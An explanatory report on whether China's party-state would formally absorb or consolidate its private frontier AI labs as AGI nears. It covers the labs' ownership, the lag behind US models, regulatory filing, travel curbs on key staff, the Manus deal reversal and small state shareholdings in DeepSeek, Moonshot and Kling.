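# Whether Beijing would formally absorb China's frontier AI labs as AGI nears

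## Chinese frontier labs, the party-state and what absorption would mean

China's strongest AI models come mostly from privately founded companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. All of them work under the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, treated as one actor. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a common assumption in Washington that Beijing could take these companies over almost overnight. The essay forecasts a slower, less visible process in which the state keeps steering firms it does not own. The difference matters most if AI reaches the point where a government would regard it as decisive for national power.

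Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, so governments will disagree about how close it is, and perhaps about whether it has arrived. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models close to the best in the world. Training takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Chinese labs have less compute than American ones, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they have made up ground by using it more efficiently. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with the right hardware can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

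### The labs

Four of the seven companies do little besides AI. The other three are internet groups where the model team is one of many departments.

| Lab | Origin | Who controls it | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | Liang Wenfeng, 2023, with money from his hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang | Unlisted as of August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (Beijing), maker of Kimi | Yang Zhilin and partners, 2023 | The founders, with Alibaba among the large investors | Unlisted as of July 2026 |
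| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (Beijing), maker of GLM | Tsinghua University researchers, 2019 | The founding team, alongside many investors | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax (Shanghai) | Yan Junjie, 2021 | Yan | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Alibaba (Hangzhou), maker of Qwen | Jack Ma and partners, 1999 | A partnership of senior managers that nominates most of the board | New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance (Beijing), maker of Doubao | Zhang Yiming, 2012 | Zhang, with large foreign investors | Unlisted |
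| Tencent (Shenzhen), maker of Hunyuan | Ma Huateng and partners, 1998 | Ma's management team; the largest shareholder is the Dutch-listed investor Prosus | Hong Kong, 2004 |

The start-ups are quickly going public. Z.ai was the first major Chinese AI developer to do so. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, gives its market value as $7 billion at listing and about $65 billion by mid-July. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so buying the company in mid-July would have cost about 600 times its annual sales. DeepSeek may also go public. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said in August that the company was preparing a possible listing.

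These differences affect what a takeover would involve. At DeepSeek, Beijing would mainly have to deal with one man. Qwen is a team inside Alibaba, a shopping and cloud-computing group with shareholders around the world, so the state would have to either carve the team out or take on the whole group. Several labs already have state funds among their shareholders. New developers also keep entering the field, so a state project that absorbed this year's leading labs could easily miss next year's. Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry, which it likens to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have begun building large language models from scratch.

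### How far behind the American frontier

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first matched the performance of today's best Chinese model. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch compares models using its Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Epoch assigns each benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) a difficulty D and a slope a, and each model one capability number C. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) and estimates the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

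Most tests of individual models in 2026 showed a lag close to the historical average. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, to be about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

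In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that alarmed Silicon Valley, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) showed how much K3's measured lag behind the US frontier depends on the test. K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking that leans heavily on agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or six months when comparing trend lines fitted to each country's releases. The analyst trusts Epoch's index more because it relies less on hand-picked weights and accounts for how hard each test is. Other results also suggest a larger gap. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on a set of research-level mathematics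 problems, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the newest American models at hacking tasks.

Some of the progress draws on other companies' models. American labs and the White House accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chris McGuire argued in an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that distillation recovers only part of the training process, and that China was using every available means to keep its lag to six to eight months.

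A government that fears losing a race would care more about how long its labs will need to match what the leader has now. That figure is a forecast, and it is larger. scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026. On the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, that would happen in late December, a little under nine months after Mythos. The trend for Chinese models as a whole puts it in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos.

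By late November there were new frontier models, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested on 206 difficult professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Two Google models came fifth and sixth, the lower with 10.1%, and no model from any other company beat that score. The best Chinese model therefore got at most about half the leader's score, even though Alibaba and Moonshot had both released new models that month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

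*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a much more favorable figure for China in October, a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. This is hard to compare with the other estimates because it measures a difference in test scores, not time. When most good models score near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can represent many months of work. Converting points to months is uncertain even on Epoch AI's index. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points since January, which Epoch equates to four months. But Epoch also finds that the frontier has advanced about 14 points a year on average since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

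A fair guess for the gap between Chinese and American labs in late 2026 is six to nine months. The true gap is more likely to be longer than shorter, because American labs hold back some of their strongest models. Chinese labs have kept the gap to roughly this size for three years under private management, which gives Beijing a reason to leave them alone. But they have never closed it, and an official who wanted a state project could use that to argue for one.

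### The state bodies

Six bodies matter most. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party organ created in 2023, sets science policy across the ministries. It does not license or fine companies, but it can name a lab's work a national priority and make the other bodies act on that priority.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the five-year plans and approves large investments, so it can speed up or delay a lab's data centre. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes industrial policy and technical standards, and can press a lab to use domestic chips or recommend it for support. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public AI services, and can refuse to register a lab's chatbot or order it off the market. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and can stop a lab from transferring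 technology abroad.

The last of the six, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), is the only one whose job is to own companies. It holds the big central state enterprises on the government's behalf and can tell them to buy a lab's services, rent it computing power or, in principle, buy the lab. So far it has pushed them to take milder steps. The Cairo Review describes a drive for central enterprises to invest in compute and support open-source collaboration.

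### A ladder of control

Most arrangements between an ordinary private company and an arm of the state fit on a ladder of six rungs. The cases below all concern one imaginary lab in Hangzhou with 300 researchers and a good open-weight model.

1. Ordinary regulation. The lab files its new chatbot with the CAC, along with test results showing that it refuses banned political topics. Two months later it gets its registration and launches. Every competitor goes through the same procedure.
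2. Steering by guidance and permits. An MIIT official rings the founder and suggests that the next model should run on Huawei chips first. Nobody writes anything down. The lab has an application for a new data centre pending with the NDRC, and the founder agrees.
3. State shareholding. A government fund buys 1% of the lab. The stake is a golden share: it comes with a board seat and a veto over any sale to foreigners. The founder still decides what to build.
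4. Mandatory access and directed work. A new rule obliges the lab to give a state testing centre every model 60 days before release. A separate order assigns forty of its engineers to a system that defends the power grid against hackers. The other 260 people carry on as before.
5. Consolidation under one project. The Central Science and Technology Commission appoints a chief scientist and tells the lab and two rivals to pool their chips for a single training run. Staff stay on their old payrolls and shareholders keep their shares, but none of the three companies chooses its own main research programme any more.
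6. Legal ownership. A central state enterprise buys out the founder and the investors. The founder becomes deputy chief engineer of a new subsidiary, and the parent company decides whether the weights stay public.

An emergency requisition also belongs on the sixth rung, because once the state takes command of the lab by wartime order, it matters little that the registered shareholders stay the same.

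The rungs are ordered from the most to the least normal arrangement for a private firm, which does not always match how much control the state has. A 1% stake with an inactive director on the board may give it less control than the phone call on rung two. The state could also skip rungs, though The Cairo Review expects that even in a crisis Beijing would first try tighter licensing, compulsory government access, control over who gets compute, and direct instructions. It would turn to expropriation only if those failed.

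### What would count as absorption

"Nationalisation" is a poor word for this debate because people use it for anything from rung two to rung six. The Cairo Review proposes asking instead who has custody of a model, who decides on its release, who controls access to it and who has final authority over it. A company can lose all four powers while its owners keep all their shares. American analysts who call China's labs nationalised in all but name mean this kind of control, and if that is the test, much of the question is already settled.

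In 2026 the US government imposed temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's ownership did not change, but during the restrictions the company did not have the final say over its own product.

Ownership can also fail to bring control. In 2010 SASAC told 78 central enterprises whose main business was not property to leave the property market, and many were still in it more than a year later. The problem would be worse with an AI lab. Much of its value is in what a few hundred people know, and they can resign. If the lab has published its weights, copies are also on servers all over the world, so the state could buy every share and get little more than an office lease and some chips.

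Formal absorption (rung six) means the party-state takes legal ownership or direct command of a lab, by purchase, merger or requisition. Consolidation (rung five) means several labs' staff, chips or models come under one directed project, whoever owns them. The rungs below these are regulation or informal control, where the state uses permits, guidance, finance and pressure to get what it wants from a private firm.

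The question is whether Beijing will formally absorb one or more of the labs that train China's best models as AGI nears and, if not, whether it will consolidate them anyway. "Near" means near in the judgement of China's leaders, since they will act on their beliefs about the technology, right or wrong. Absorption would include a central state enterprise buying a controlling stake in Z.ai, or a forced transfer of the Qwen team out of Alibaba, even if the rest of Alibaba stayed private. A golden share in Moonshot would not count. If a government laboratory trained a better model than any of the companies and the state left the companies alone, China would have a state AGI project without having absorbed any of them.

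## How Beijing controls private labs without owning them

Without holding any shares in a private lab, the party-state can already decide whether the lab's chatbot reaches the Chinese public, whether its senior researchers may go abroad and whether a foreigner may buy the lab. Golden shares give the party-state extra rights at some firms, but the tools below work on any lab.

### Registration before release

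A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first file it with the CAC, through the regulator's local office. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the filing gives the state information on how the developer trained its algorithms and a security self-assessment that the developer must pass.

A filing takes three to six months, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. The developer tests its model on more than 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks, and keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates weekly. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

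Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was among the 346 services on the CAC's list at the end of March 2025. The list had grown to 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Tech Jack Solutions knows of no public refusal, which it attributes to officials raising problems in consultations beforehand. Officials have plenty of discretion to do this, since the procedures were loosely formalised and kept changing, according to Chinese lawyers who had handled filings and spoke to the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

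Registration covers services for the public, which is an important limit where AGI is concerned. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* advises that internal research and tools for a company's own staff generally fall outside it. A lab could therefore train the strongest model in the country and use it only to speed up its own research without having to register.

### Party cells

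The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires the firm to provide for the organisation's activities. In a state enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. A private firm's committee has no formal right to do this, but it runs study sessions, recruits members and gives officials a contact inside the company.

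ByteDance has had a Party committee since 2017. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. Zhang Yiming, then chief executive, apologised in public and promised to strengthen Party-building and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee had evidently not kept the app's content acceptable to regulators, who had to intervene themselves. No Party cell is known to have decided what a frontier lab trains. The Cairo Review lists deeper party-state embedding among the measures Beijing would try in a crisis, which suggests that there is still room for it.

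### Travel limits on key staff

In March 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model upset assumptions about how much compute a leading model needs, the company's staff began handing in their passports. The formal reason, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Employers presented the travel curbs sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and no court reviewed them in either case.

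Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that government agencies had extended travel limits to other private companies, including Alibaba. Those affected now need official approval before any trip abroad. Some AI engineers previously only had to report their travel plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, which adds that officials choose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions and not simply for their employer or rank. Academics and managers of state enterprises have faced such rules for years. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, says that applying them to private firms is new.

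Some of Beijing's travel restrictions now have a firmer legal basis. Under State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026, MOFCOM and other departments can bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The rules set no time limit for this kind of ban, while the other kinds run from six months to three years (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). But because the rules require a violation, collecting the passports of people who have done nothing wrong still rests on informal pressure. The Next Web doubts that this will be easy to enforce as the number of people affected grows from a handful to several thousand.

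### Foreign buyers and foreign money

Manus, a company started in Wuhan and Beijing, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding by itself. Chinese media praised the agent highly when it launched in March 2025. That summer the founders moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore and shut down the Chinese operation. In December Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, promising that no Chinese ownership would remain.

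On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM announced that it would assess the deal. In March the NDRC called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore but attended. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

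On 27 April, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment issued a one-sentence order that prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, without giving reasons. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, explains why the state chose this tool. Export controls and data-transfer rules do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Merger law might have, but it requires evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation. The investment-review rules date from 2021, and regulators had never used them to undo a deal that had already closed.

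It was unclear whether the order would work. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* pointed out that the rules cover investments inside China, while the buyer was American and the target was in Singapore. Meta maintained that the purchase had complied with the law, but it gave way. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. In August Manus announced that it would be independent again and scheduled some users' data from its months under Meta for deletion. In October it raised more than $500 million and began reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

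The founders were in China and could not leave, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. These facts probably mattered more than the wording of the rules. Beijing would have less leverage over a buyer with no Chinese business and founders who stayed outside China. With the founders in the country and the foreign owner on its way out, Beijing had an unusually good opportunity to absorb Manus by putting it under a state enterprise, but it let Manus become an independent firm again.

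The state has also moved against foreign investment in the labs. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several firms, including Moonshot, to turn down American capital unless they had explicit approval. In May the NDRC said it had never required technology companies to refuse foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Bloomberg had described a narrower restriction than the one the NDRC denied. So far the labs have not lacked capital. In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent.

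### Data and security investigations

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models by forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12 million, all within 14 days. According to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), some of the requests came from users who did not know where they were being sent, and some concerned military sites.

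The CAC was concerned about Chinese data leaving the country. It summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, and questioned staff at both. The CAC can impose penalties without going to court, but it had not decided on any when The Information broke the story on 22 September.

The case is good evidence that the regulator is powerful, but it gives little evidence that the regulator can detect misuse on its own. Anthropic's report covered misuse dating back to December 2025. The labs had registered their services, and at least one was already holding its employees' passports. Even so, the investigation began only because an American competitor published a report.

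### Guidance on which chips to buy

Beijing wants its AI industry to run on Chinese chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the state guarantees a market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers through procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal advice to state-linked clouds and data centres to move away from Nvidia. Private companies get such advice too. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Companies told to do this have to cancel their orders and adapt their software to other hardware.

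A month earlier the same newspaper had reported a less successful case. Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company tried, ran into persistent technical trouble and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Huawei's chips for running the finished model. Officials could get DeepSeek to make the attempt, but they couldn't make the chips work. Owning DeepSeek would not have helped with that. (Whether the state might make labs share scarce chips is a separate matter.)

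### The argument that this is enough

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize a lab because it has so many other ways to direct one. Beijing already has many of an owner's powers. It can veto who buys a lab and what the lab sells, and it has considerable influence over who runs it. It has little use for profits, and most of these start-ups make none. A takeover would mainly leave Beijing covering the payroll and losses and taking the blame when a model fails.

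The current five-year plan fits this view. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang highlights "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a new technology develop and intervene quickly once a concrete risk appears. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents, notes in the same forum that the plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners in state-funded projects, but he warns that it gives few specifics. Still, a government preparing to absorb its labs would have little reason to promise them more autonomy.

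This argument is strong as long as the state mainly wants to prevent things. In nearly every case above, it prohibited or delayed something: a launch, travel, a sale to Meta or a chip purchase. Informal control has worked well for this purpose. The labs file their models, and The Next Web reported that Moonshot was considering moving its legal home back to mainland China after the Manus order. Moonshot is not known to have been ordered to do so.

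The evidence that travel curbs help keep researchers is thinner. The Next Web cites an 89% fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States since 2017, but that count starts eight years before DeepSeek's staff gave up their passports. A researcher who can't leave the country can still quit the lab or put in little effort. Damien Ma of Carnegie China said that for retaining talent "carrots are more important than sticks".

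### What informal control has not been shown to deliver

A state AGI project would need more from the labs than good behaviour, and four demands stand out. No Chinese frontier lab is publicly known to have met any of them under informal pressure, though that may be because nobody has asked. Some of the demands are much harder to meet than others.

Stopping a training run is probably the easiest thing for Beijing to do, and a call to the founder would probably be enough. The order would be another prohibition, and the lab would struggle to hide a big run because it uses so much electricity and so many chips.

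An unreleased model is harder to hand over. The weights are easy to copy, but an official who receives a file cannot easily tell whether it is the lab's best model or an older one. To check, the state would need its own testers with access to the lab's records. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, so the armed forces do not seem to have that kind of access either.

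Getting labs to share research secrets with rivals is harder still. Labs that publish their weights already give competitors the finished product, but they can withhold their training data, failed experiments and know-how. The closest precedent comes from finance. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give their customers' loan data to Baihang, a state-backed credit bureau in which affiliates of both held shares. In November 2020 Beijing blocked the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, then forced it to restructure. Only after that, in September 2021, did Ant's consumer-lending service say it would supply its data to the central bank's credit system. Beijing secured this commitment without nationalising any company, but it took two years and one of the harshest corporate crackdowns in recent Chinese history. Research skill is also much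 harder to hand over than loan records.

Beijing can make companies drop commercial work. In July 2021 it ordered firms that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profit, which wiped out most of the industry's market value. Beijing didn't need the tutors afterwards, but in an AGI project it would need the engineers to work at least as hard on the state's problem as they had on their own projects.

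### When ownership would add something

Economists point out that a contract or an order cannot cover everything, and that the owner decides whatever it leaves out. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) that public ownership makes most sense where a private supplier can cut costs in ways that damage quality and that a contract cannot rule out, and where innovation matters little. Innovation matters a great deal in frontier AI, which favours leaving the labs private. If AGI seemed close, though, Chinese leaders might come to care less about further innovation and more about what a lab was secretly doing with the model it already had.

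The levers would be weakest against a lab that Beijing could not do without. Pulling a chatbot from the market is a serious threat when its maker is one of seven labs. If one lab were clearly ahead and the state needed its next model, cutting the lab's revenue would delay that model. That makes The Cairo Review's first condition for harsher measures, an indispensable lab that resists guidance, the most convincing of its five. Even then, replacing the founder might be enough.

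Poor visibility is a weaker reason to buy a lab than it seems. The relaying of user data to Claude shows that the CAC can miss a great deal, and it would see even less of a model that was never released. But the state could station inspectors in a lab without buying it, and managers of state enterprises also hide things from Beijing. Ownership would also do little about labs that train on computers abroad, another concern raised in The Cairo Review, because the chips would still be under foreign law.

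Ownership would help most if Beijing wanted a lab to give up its business. Z.ai and MiniMax have outside shareholders and must disclose important news to the Hong Kong stock exchange, so neither could quietly stop selling its models and spend two years on a secret state project. Beijing could order them to do it anyway and leave the shareholders with the loss, but that would frighten investors away from every other Chinese lab. Buying the shareholders out would spare them the loss and be less likely to scare other investors.

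## State shareholdings in the labs

In 2026 state investors bought shares in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. The stakes whose size is public are all below 1.5%. A stake that small gives the state almost no say in how a lab is run unless it carries special rights, and nobody has reported a state veto or a state-appointed director at any of the three.

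### Where the money comes from

*How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state capital reaches technology companies through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. These investors have different bosses and different goals.

The most important national fund here is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which dates from January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan (about $9 billion). About 99.9% of its money comes from the third phase of the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor investment fund, whose largest shareholder is the finance ministry, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) article *国家人工智能基金，14亿元战略入股！快手大涨*. But Shanghai's state-asset regulator controls the company that manages the AI fund, so even this fund is not simply an arm of one ministry in Beijing.

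The AI fund does not publish a list of its investments. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a post on the investment blog 战投观察, found about 16 in company records and press reports, with known amounts totalling around 5.4 billion yuan. That is less than a tenth of the fund's capital after 21 months, though the true total must be higher because some amounts are undisclosed.

City and provincial funds usually want something local in return, such as an office, jobs or tax revenue. Z.ai benefited from this in March 2025, when it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors tied to the city of Hangzhou, 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu within a few weeks.

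State-owned companies tend to invest in firms they can also buy from. According to 战投观察, China Mobile's 26-billion-yuan investment fund has backed 58 companies, about 43 of them in AI, quantum computing or robotics. One, a quantum start-up, already supplied China Mobile's cloud business and began joint research after the investment. An investor that is also a big customer can influence a small company a good deal without winning a shareholder vote.

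### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan. The largest contributor was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in around 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) lists the others in *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化* (2026): Tencent with 10 billion, the battery maker CATL with 5 billion, JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital with 3 billion each, and the state AI fund with 1 billion. The Big Fund, which the press had expected to lead the round, took part only through the AI fund, which it finances and which contributed about 2% of the total.

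DeepSeek never announced any of this, but public records support the outline. In July, the company register showed that the AI fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek and that a partnership pooling the other outside investors held 8.52%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The price comes from a stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which had invested in a fund run by the investment firm Monolith. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that Monolith's fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at 350.88 billion yuan (the $67 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars).

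The two records are consistent. Monolith had 9.7% of the partnership, and 9.7% of 8.52% is 0.83%. At the same price per share, the AI fund's 0.28% would have cost about 980 million yuan, close to the reported 1 billion. Jiang's source gave a higher valuation, about 400 billion yuan. The filing is better evidence, but it does not show whether Monolith's shares were new or carried special rights.

The second round, in October, brought in much more state money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that it raised nearly $16 billion from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The register entries followed in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that a new partnership held 17.3% of DeepSeek, which is now worth about 615.5 billion yuan. China Mobile and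 an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, each supplied around 7.7% of the partnership's money. China Telecom supplied less.

That gives China Mobile about 1.3% of DeepSeek for roughly 8 billion yuan. The AI fund's stake would have shrunk to 0.23% if it bought no more shares. Including the stakes of Citic and China Telecom, the state's visible holdings come to 3% or 4% of the company, up from 0.28% in the summer.

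Liang kept control mainly by selling little. After both rounds, outside investors own just under a quarter of DeepSeek. The rest belongs to those who held shares before June, chiefly Liang, so he almost certainly has a majority. Most of the outside investors also hold their shares through partnerships. In a Chinese limited partnership, the general partner manages the business rather than the passive investors, so Tencent may have less formal say than one would expect from the size of its investment. The AI fund's first-round stake is an exception because it is on DeepSeek's register in the fund's own name.

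### Moonshot and Kling

Moonshot's valuation rose from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $35 billion in July, when it closed a round of more than $3.5 billion, according to the Securities Times article *月之暗面35亿美元融资背后*. The state AI fund is among its shareholders, as the news site Jiemian confirms in *新石器完成近4亿美元融资，国家人工智能产业投资基金领投* (2026). 战投观察 names the fund as leader of the July round, but the size of its stake is not public. Even the entire round would have bought only about 10% of Moonshot. A fund linked to the national social security fund, China's pension reserve, also became a shareholder that month, according to Ifeng's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026).

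Kling is the best-documented case because Kuaishou's shares trade in Hong Kong. In July Kuaishou announced that Kling had raised nearly $3 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. The buyers included state investment vehicles as well as technology and entertainment companies (Jiang, 2026, *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*). The AI fund invested 1.4 billion yuan on 31 August for a stake of about 1.14% and received a repurchase right (National Business Daily, 2026, *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元*). Investors use such rights to make a company buy back their shares if it misses a target, often a deadline for going public. A state preparing to take over Kling would have little use for a right to sell its shares back. An arm of the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand, which invested a tenth as much on the same day, also received a repurchase right.

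### What 0.28% can command

Under Chinese company law, a shareholder's formal power in a limited company depends mostly on its share of the votes. Shareholders vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the company's articles provide otherwise.

| Share of votes | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Any | Vote; read minutes and financial reports; ask to inspect the accounts |
| 10% | Force an extraordinary shareholders' meeting |
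| More than one third | Block a merger, a change of capital or a change to the articles |
| More than half | Pass ordinary resolutions, which normally include choosing directors |
| Two thirds | Pass the major changes that a one-third holder could block |

The AI fund has 980 million yuan in DeepSeek, a company worth 350 billion, and a stake that small would not let it stop DeepSeek from publishing the weights of its next model. The fund could read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and ask to see the accounts, but neither would contain the weights or the training data. It would need more than 35 times as many shares to call a meeting by itself, and if the question went to a vote, the other shareholders could outvote it by about 350 to one. It could sell its stake if it found a buyer, but that would not stop the release.

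The fund's manager could also ask a ministry to ring Liang, but officials can make that call without the fund owning a single share.

The fund may have more power over DeepSeek than its shareholding alone would give it, since investors can negotiate extra rights by contract, including board seats, and the terms of the DeepSeek deals are private. China Mobile may also have more influence than its shareholding would give it. If it supplies DeepSeek with computing power or becomes a large customer, Liang will have to listen to it regardless of its voting rights.

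### Golden shares

A golden share gives an investor power that depends little on how much it paid. Britain made golden shares famous in the 1980s, when the government sold off state companies but kept special shares that could block a takeover. China mostly uses them to gain rights in private companies that the state never owned.

In April 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, which holds licences for its Chinese apps. The buyer's owners included the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had set up with the finance ministry. The stake came with one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official who had worked at the CAC. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave Wu authority over content and a say in business strategy, mergers and executive pay. It also reported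 that month that an arm of the fund had taken 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a digital media subsidiary of Alibaba.

Such a stake can cost very little. The social media company Weibo disclosed that in 2020 a state investor paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary, a board seat, and vetoes over some content decisions and future fundraising. The AI fund paid about 90 times as much for its stake in DeepSeek, where it has no known board seat or veto.

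The China Internet Investment Fund also invests like a patient venture capitalist, so a fund's name alone does not show what kind of shareholder it is. 战投观察 counts 100 companies in its portfolio, 36 of which have gone public. The fund led a 600-million-yuan round in the speech-technology firm Unisound in 2018, then waited seven years for the company to list.

The golden shares at ByteDance, Alibaba and Weibo were about what people could read and watch. Golden shares suited to AGI would need to carry other powers, such as a veto over publishing model weights or a right to test unreleased models. No lab is known to have granted such powers. Granting them would give the state far more control over a lab's research than China Mobile gained from its 8 billion yuan investment.

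### First step to ownership, or industrial policy?

The benign explanation for these purchases is that Chinese technology needs funding and private investors have pulled back. According to figures Chen cites from the data provider Zerone, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

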